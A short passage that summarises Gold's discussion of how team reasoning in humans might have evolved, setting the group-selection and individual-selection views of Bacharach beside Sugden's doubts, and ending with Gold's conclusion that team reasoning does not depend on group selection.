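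Michael Bacharach thought that selection between groups had led people to identify with groups and reason as teams. Gold notes that he also suggested individual selection could have produced this, because human ancestors faced many kinds of games and a single way of reasoning that did well in most of them would have saved mental effort. Robert Sugden doubts that the conditions for group selection ever existed, and connects team reasoning to reciprocity and the pleasure people take in sharing others' feelings. Gold adds that this fellow-feeling might have evolved when most of a person's group were relatives, and might now extend to unrelated members by mistake.

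Gold concludes that team reasoning and group selection do not depend on each other. If group selection never happened, team reasoning could have evolved in another way, and if it did happen, it might have produced loyal individuals who never ask what "we" should do. Doubts about group selection therefore do not count against team reasoning, but evolutionary models can show only that natural selection could have produced team reasoners, and evidence about how people think is needed to show that it did.
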